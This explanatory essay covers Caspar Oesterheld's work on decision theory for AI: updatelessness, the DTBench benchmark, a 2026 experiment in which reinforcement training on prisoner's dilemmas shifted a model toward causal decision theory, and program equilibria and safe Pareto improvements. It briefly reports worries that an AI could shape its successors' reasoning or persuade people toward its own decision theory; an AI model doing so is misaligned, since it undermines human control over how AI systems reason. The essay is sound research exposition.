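An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT), which the two authors propose, also refuses to pay. The predictor's model of the woman runs the same decision procedure she does, so paying would change when she gets letters but not whether she has termites. The same reasoning gives a more surprising answer when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. An agent who follows FDT and sees the million still takes only that box, leaving behind $1,000 that she can see and could safely take. She reasons that if her procedure told her to take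 both boxes on seeing the million, she would probably have found the million-dollar box empty.

Another reply is to keep EDT and question what the woman learns from the letter. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, observes that if a predictor simulates you to predict what you will do, you can't know whether you are the real person or the simulation. If you could tell, the simulation would be useless. He says this uncertainty makes decision theories "more updateless", because you reason without knowing your position in the problem.

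Whether this is enough to stop her from paying depends on how she uses the evidence that she exists and is reading the letter. Suppose the predictor always simulates her reading it, termites or not, and that the simulated woman cares about the real one's money. Someone then reads the letter in either case, so she might reason that reading it gives her no evidence about termites. The chance of termites stays at 1%, her average losses are again $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, and she refuses. But she might give more weight to situations with more readers. If she pays, there are two readers when the house is sound and one when it has termites. If she refuses, there is one reader when the house is sound and two when it has termites. Paying then lowers her probability of termites to about 0.5%, and refusing raises it to about 2%. Her expected losses are about $6,000 if she pays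 and $19,800 if she refuses, so she pays.

An evidentialist who gives more weight to situations with more observers can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses a case in which scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell one waking from another. On Sunday they offer her a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which is worth $1.50 on average. At each waking they offer her another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

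Tails produces twice as many wakings, so when Beauty wakes she puts its probability at two thirds. As an evidentialist she also expects to make the same choice at both wakings, so she counts the second bet as winning $12 in total on tails. She values the bet at (2 × $12 − $19) / 3, or about $1.67, and accepts it. Across the two bets she then loses $2 whether the coin lands heads ($17 − $19) or tails ($12 − $14). In effect she counts the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. If she had kept the probability of tails at one half, she would have expected to lose $3.50 on the second bet and declined it.

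According to the essay, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2024 that EDT without this extra update does as well as possible, judged from Sunday. The proof assumes that people choose alike exactly when they have the same evidence, and that each cares about the others' payoffs as much as her own. The essay still defends the update. If Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will commit to only the first bet. If she can't, she wakes up believing that tails is likely and has no reason to act as if she didn't. This defense is consistent, but it makes it harder to criticize CDT for leading to a sure loss, since the causal reasoner in Oesterheld and Conitzer's earlier bet also loses only because he can't commit in time.

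### What updatelessness costs

Committing in advance is valuable in problems you already understand. But if your beliefs were badly wrong when you committed, you are stuck with policies that suit a world you don't live in. You could also learn mathematical facts after committing. For example, Omega could replace the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, and pay you if the digit is even and you would have paid had it been odd. If you don't yet know the digit, you would gain in expectation by committing to pay if it is odd. But for almost any other purpose, you would want your choices to depend on correct arithmetic. An updateless agent therefore has to decide which facts its choices may depend on. It can't wait until it has learned them all, because its decision would then depend on those facts.

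Defenders of updatelessness reply that this misdescribes the theory. They say an updateless agent can learn anything it likes, and responds to each piece of news as its earlier self would have wanted. An agent who updates, by contrast, has reason to avoid information, because what it learns can lead it to abandon its earlier plans. Oesterheld made part of this reply in 2017, when he wrote that updateless agents do react to information but in a different way. The reply answers the charge that updateless agents must stay ignorant, but it doesn't settle which policy they should choose if their starting beliefs are poor.

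Bargaining makes this more serious. Suppose two parties must each either insist or give way. If only one insists, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they get 4 each, and if both insist, they lose 20 each. A party that thinks the other is 80% likely to give way expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 from insisting and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from giving way, so it commits to insisting. If the other party starts with the same belief and does the same, both lose 20. Waiting to see what the other does would have prevented this, but a party known to wait invites the other to insist. Each therefore has a reason to commit before it learns much about the other, which is called a commitment race. If both had put the chance at 70%, each would have expected more from giving way, and both would have got 4. Updatelessness has each party act on its initial beliefs, but it doesn't make those beliefs compatible.

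Beliefs can also be incomplete. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents who think of possibilities they had never considered and then form new starting beliefs that include them. Such agents would like to do what is best by these new beliefs and also be safe from exploitation, but the essay reports a proof that in general they can't do both.

In the 2023 interview, Filan described the updateless ideal as reliably doing whatever you wish you had committed to, and hoped that there was only one such thing. Oesterheld answered that when a game between several agents has more than one stable outcome, it is "very unclear" what that would be. He also said that these theories aim to make commitments unnecessary by building them in. His 2017 argument works best when one policy is obviously best for everyone, as in the donation game.

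### Which decision theory AI should have

Oesterheld's most definite aim for AI is to keep systems from drifting into CDT. In the 2025 funding proposal on Manifund, he and his colleagues argue that AI systems that follow CDT would be worse at cooperating and open to exploitation by anyone who can predict them, which could make even a well-meaning system serve someone else's ends.

They also worry that CDT could become locked in. A CDT system that can influence how its successors reason will favor successors that reason much as it does, and greater intelligence won't necessarily change that. AI systems might also persuade people to accept CDT, since most people have no firm views on decision theory. The team acknowledges that other decision theories can become locked in the same way, so the argument is against settling on any theory by accident.

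The charges of exploitability and lock-in partly conflict. A causal reasoner who foresees the two-box bet before anyone has predicted him will commit to refusing it. A system that had turned itself into son-of-CDT would therefore be safe from later predictors of this kind, but anyone who had modelled it before the change could still exploit it. It would also still not cooperate with copies that existed before the change.

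The proposal gives several reasons why AI systems might end up with CDT. Game theorists usually assume it, many academics favour it, and developers might choose it because it could make systems easier to control. Another reason is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well in training. The team expects training several agents together to produce mostly behaviour that fits CDT. Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the project, called the project very promising but worried that it might make no progress, or that any progress might do harm.

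Oesterheld and colleagues built a test called DTBench to find out how AI systems reason about these questions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, he wrote most of the test's 537 multiple-choice questions. The 407 questions with objectively correct answers test whether a model understands decision theory. Random guessing would get 40% of them right, and the benchmark's creators think a perfect score is achievable or nearly so. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Epoch AI leaves these out of its scores, so the scores don't measure which theory a model favours.

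Oesterheld advised on a 2026 experiment that used the attitude questions to test the worry about reinforcement learning. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both copies cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got nothing. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem, scored each against the others and reinforced those that did better than average. If half of the 16 cooperate, the cooperators average about −0.07 points and the defectors about 1.07, so the training favours defection, even though everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect.

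After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. So learning to defect also changed what the model said about decision theory in the abstract. But the researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources. Ordinary training is unlikely to push so directly towards defection, and developers might easily be able to reverse the change.

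None of this is an argument for building updateless AI. The Manifund proposal argues against CDT and for thinking carefully about what should replace it, but it mentions updatelessness only as something the team hopes a later version of the benchmark will measure. The current attitude questions compare EDT with CDT, which can be misleading if a model is updateless. A model that refused to pay in XOR blackmail because it was updateless would give the same answer as a model that followed CDT. When both boxes are transparent, CDT and EDT both take the extra $1,000, so a model that left it would agree with neither theory.

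The distinction already matters for current models. The researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, 100 times each, and both chose FDT every time. Before its training, Kimi also tended to favour FDT and updateless theories over EDT when it rejected CDT. These answers don't show whether the models would pay Omega after the coin had landed tails.

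## Program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements

A superrational agent infers from its own choice what a similar agent will do. Computer programs sometimes don't need this inference, because one program can read another's source code. In much of his work on game theory, Oesterheld studies what players could achieve if they submitted such programs to play for them.

In February 2026 he explained the idea to Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, using a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. If both give, each gets $3, and if both take, each gets $1. If only one takes, the taker gets $4 and the giver gets nothing. Taking always pays $1 more than giving, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will take.

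In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and then chooses an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

### Exact copies and proofs

The simplest cooperative program gives if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise takes. If both players submit it, each gets $3. Neither has a reason to switch, because a player who submits a different program faces one that takes, and so gets at most $1.

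This works only if both players submit exactly the same text. If one of them leaves a stray space in the code, the programs no longer match and both take. The same happens if one player writes "if the programs are the same, give, otherwise take" and the other writes "if they differ, take, otherwise give". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but those who write their programs separately are unlikely to choose the same one.

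Comparing code can also sustain lopsided outcomes. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, proved that players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could get if all the others punished them. For example, one player might always give while the other gives only 60% of the time. The first then averages $1.80 and the second $3.40. The first player accepts this because the second player's program will otherwise always take, leaving the first with $1. Such results are called folk theorems. Game theorists often welcome them, but Oesterheld has mixed feelings because they allow so many bad outcomes.

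One way to make cooperation less fragile is to have the programs prove things about each other. A program can search for a proof that if it gives, its opponent will give too, and give only if it finds one. The proof is trivial against an exact copy, and hardly any harder if the copy has a stray space. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues proposed a bolder version, which gives if it can prove outright that the opponent will give. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs find the proof and cooperate, even though the reasoning seems circular. Andrew Critch later showed that this still works when the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. Oesterheld likes this approach but doubts that one could prove much about many real programs, such as large neural networks.

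### Simulating the opponent

A more obvious idea is to run the opponent's program and copy what it does. But if both players do this, each program runs the other forever. Oesterheld's solution, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is a program that works as follows:

1. With a small probability ε, give without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent's program playing against this one.
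3. Do whatever the simulated opponent did.

When two of these programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each run has a probability ε of ending the chain, so the chance that the chain never ends is zero. With ε = 0.05, the chance that it goes beyond 100 runs is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The average number of runs, N, satisfies N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, because there is always one run and, with probability 1 − ε, a new chain after it. N is therefore 1/ε, which is 20 when ε = 0.05. The last program in the chain gives, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both players always give.

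If a player submits a program that always takes, he gets $1 from his own choice, plus $3 in the 5% of cases where the opponent gives without looking. He averages $1.15, compared with $3 for a player who cooperates. In general he gets 1 + 3ε, so cooperation is stable if ε is at most two thirds. Taking only some of the time doesn't help, because each percentage point of taking earns him one cent and costs him 2.85 cents in lost gifts.

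The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Oesterheld showed that other strategies that respond only to the last move can similarly be turned into programs. A smaller ε reduces a defector's gain but makes the chain longer. At ε = 0.01, the defector gets only $1.03 and the average chain has 100 runs. Filan found the repeated runs wasteful, and Oesterheld agreed, though he thought a well-designed compiler could often compute the result without running the whole chain.

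Stray spaces in the opponent's code don't affect this program, because it responds only to what the opponent does. It also cooperates with the simpler proof-based program. The proof-based program can prove that if it gives, Oesterheld's program will give too. It therefore gives, and Oesterheld's program copies it.

### What the simulating program can't do

Oesterheld's program also gives to an opponent that gives unconditionally, so it gets $3 when it could have had $4 by taking. He isn't sure how bad this is. A shrewd player might choose at random between a program that always gives and one that gives only to programs that would give to the first. Taking from the unconditional giver would then be risky. In a tournament with many careless entries, however, he would try to exploit unconditional givers. It is hard to tell whether an opponent would still give if your program took, because you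 have to work out what would happen if your program did something it doesn't do.

He also concedes that "robust" has no formal definition here, which puzzled a game theorist who saw his later work at a conference. Intuitively, a harmless change to a program shouldn't destroy cooperation, but it is much less clear how a program should respond to an opponent that defects 5% of the time.

The program also needs to run the opponent's code, which the opponent may want to keep secret. Oesterheld has worked with Treutlein, Conitzer and others on a version in which each player learns only a number showing how much the two players' strategies differ. Players can cooperate if they are similar enough and defect otherwise. As he told Filan in 2023, the number has to measure similarity in how they play this particular game, because two programs might be 99% the same and differ only in the part that decides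 whether to cooperate.

The researchers trained two neural networks in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other. Randomly initialized networks learned to defect, because being similar to an opponent has no benefit if the opponent ignores similarity. If the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and to do well against random opponents, the networks later settled on at least partial cooperation. So cooperation can be stable even when it is hard for a learning system to find.

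### More than two players

With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and the number of simulations can grow without limit. If each program skips simulation with probability ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the chance that they all finish is only about 5%. A program could simulate just one opponent, chosen at random, but in some games it has to identify who defected first, and an opponent that defects in the simulation may only be punishing another player.

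In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this by giving each program a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.61, 0.32, 0.02. The program runs every player once on the list starting at 0.32 and once on the list starting at 0.02. The runs starting at 0.02 act at once, and the runs starting at 0.32 simulate only runs starting at 0.02. All the simulations therefore stop at the same number, however many players there are. The programs also need to store results they have already computed, because otherwise the average running time is infinite when ε is small.

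If all players have access to the same list of random numbers, these programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the payoff the others could hold them to. These are nearly all the outcomes that programs can sustain by comparing code, and these programs don't need identical text. But the players still have to agree on the source of the random numbers. The theorem also requires them to use the same ε, though the programs still halt if they don't.

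In the 2026 interview, Filan asked what would happen if two players used different public lists. Oesterheld answered that the programs would halt when both lists gave the signal, but he later corrected this in a note to the transcript. The note explains that each program would run its simulations on its own list and halt as usual, but the players' actual moves would be no better coordinated than if they had no shared list.

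Cooper and colleagues illustrate this loss with an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one grabs what she can, she gets 14 and the others get nothing. But if two of them hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal split and each pirate gets 9. With a shared list, the threat of lawyers is enough to make all three cooperate.

Without shared random numbers, a pirate can use her private ones to defect three quarters of the time. The other two each simulate her with their own numbers, so each detects a defection with probability at most three quarters, independently of the other and of what she actually does. Both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. She gets 9 in those cases and an average of 13 in the rest, for an overall average of 10.75, more than the 10 she gets from cooperating. If the others respond by grabbing gold themselves, she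 still averages about 10.66.

The paper proves that programs that rely only on simulating each other cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. This limit does not apply in games where each player's choice changes everyone's payoff by an amount that doesn't depend on what the others choose. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes are possible in other games.

### Replacing troops with flags

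Players who can read each other's code still have to choose which of many possible equilibria to aim for. Each may insist on the one it prefers, with disastrous results if neither gives way. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for ways to make such failures less harmful without settling who should win. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how delegates play a game that leaves no player worse off, whatever the delegates would have done in the original game.

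One of their examples is the demand game, which Oesterheld described to Filan as a dispute between two countries over some land. Each government lets a commission decide whether to send troops. Say the land is worth 4 to each country and a war costs each of them 10. The governments could agree to have their commissions decide whether to send someone with a flag instead of troops, and instruct them to act as if two flags were as bad as a war. If both commissions send a flag, the governments divide the land.

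| | Real payoffs with troops (A, B) | Real payoffs with flags (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Only A sends | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Only B sends | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Neither sends | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both send | −10, −10 | 2, 2 |

Suppose each government is 90% sure that the other side will back down. Each then values sending troops at 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, so neither would agree to divide the land and get 2. But both would accept the flags, even though they disagree about who would back down, because each values sending a flag at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. If both are wrong about the other side, they get 2 each instead of −10.

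The method depends on two assumptions about the delegates, which Oesterheld and Nathaniel Sauerberg also use in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). First, delegates never choose an option if some other option is better whatever the other side does, so deleting such options doesn't affect play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs, so a commission that would have sent troops will send a flag instead.

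Each government also needs to know that the other has changed its instructions. Program equilibrium can help, because each government could write its instructions as a program that switches to flags only if the other government's program does the same.

### Which improvement to choose, and whether it changes behaviour

The governments still have to decide what happens when both sides plant a flag. They could divide the land or give all of it to one side, and either outcome would be better for both governments than war. Filan objected that this brings back the original problem, since each side could threaten war unless it gets the outcome it likes best.

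Oesterheld accepts that this makes SPIs useless in some settings, but he thinks they help when they replace an outcome that is worse for both sides than any efficient agreement. In the example, a government that lets the other side have all the land whenever both send flags gets 0 instead of −10. He contrasts this with two people dividing the shares in a start-up, where someone who accepts the least she would settle for gains nothing from the deal.

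This reply works if at least one side is willing to accept its least favourite version. A government that expects the other to do this has a reason to hold out for more, and if both hold out they may still go to war. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial answer in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Their programs first compute what they would have done by default and renegotiate only if the result is wasteful. Under certain assumptions about players' beliefs, no player expects to lose by using a program that guarantees them at least their worst efficient outcome.

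Another objection, which Filan took from a post by the game theorist Vojta Kovařík, is that an SPI may change the behaviour it relies on. Oesterheld discussed this using a one-sided SPI called a surrogate goal. In the example, someone says you owe him $20 and may threaten to have your online bank account closed unless your AI agent pays. You open a second account that you don't need, and instruct the agent to protect it as if it were the real one and to ignore threats against the real one. He can threaten the second account just as effectively, but if your agent refuses and he carries out the threat, you lose nothing you care about.

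You now have a reason to hire a tougher agent, since its refusals no longer hurt you. You might also secretly tell it not to care about the second account. Anyone who suspects you of either will ignore the second account and threaten the real one. Oesterheld agreed that this can make the method unworkable. He thought it could still work if others could see how you normally behave, for example because you use the same agent in disputes where no SPI is available. That would reassure the other side about which agent you use, but you would still have to be unable to give the secret instruction.

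Filan also worried that people would deliberately give a powerful AI system goals they don't share, in situations they may not fully understand. Oesterheld expects that in practice they would give it a general instruction to look for SPIs whenever it faces a strategic conflict, and leave the details to the system.

### Improvements without false goals

Later work doesn't always require delegates to care about the wrong thing. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, the players themselves choose between tokens, which are words with no meaning of their own. The players commit beforehand to the actions they will take and the payments they will make for each combination of tokens.

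Their example is a version of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and leaves her with nothing. She would never choose to concede, because swerving is always better for her. But conceding produces a higher total payoff than any other outcome, so the players can use it and share the proceeds.

| Tokens (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs with tokens | What the players do |
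|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and receives 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and receives 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and receives 4 |

Every payoff with tokens is 2.5 plus half the original payoff, so the incentives are unchanged and the players should choose as before. No player is worse off in any row. Some of the waste has to remain, however, because if two "dare" tokens also led to 4 each, daring would be safer than before, and the players might choose differently.

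Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a way for the players to profit even from this waste. In ordinary Chicken, where nobody can concede, the payoffs add up to −18 if both players dare and to 6 otherwise. The players can sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both choose the "dare" token. If they both choose it, they play an outcome worth 6 in total and pay the outsider 24, which leaves each of them with −9, the same as if both had dared in the original game. A buyer who thinks each player will choose "dare" with probability 1/6 should pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, and the players keep this whatever happens. The buyer must have no influence on the game, and the players shouldn't learn the price until afterwards, because they could infer from it what the buyer expects them to do.

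If the players can pay each other, a computer can decide, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, whether a token SPI exists. In tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, token games with payments produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods, and with larger gains. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which SPI to use, because payments let one player gain at the other's expense.

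Oesterheld and Conitzer also extended the idea beyond delegation. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who decides which game other people will play, such as a rule designer. She can sometimes tell that one game will turn out better than another even though she can't predict how people will play either.
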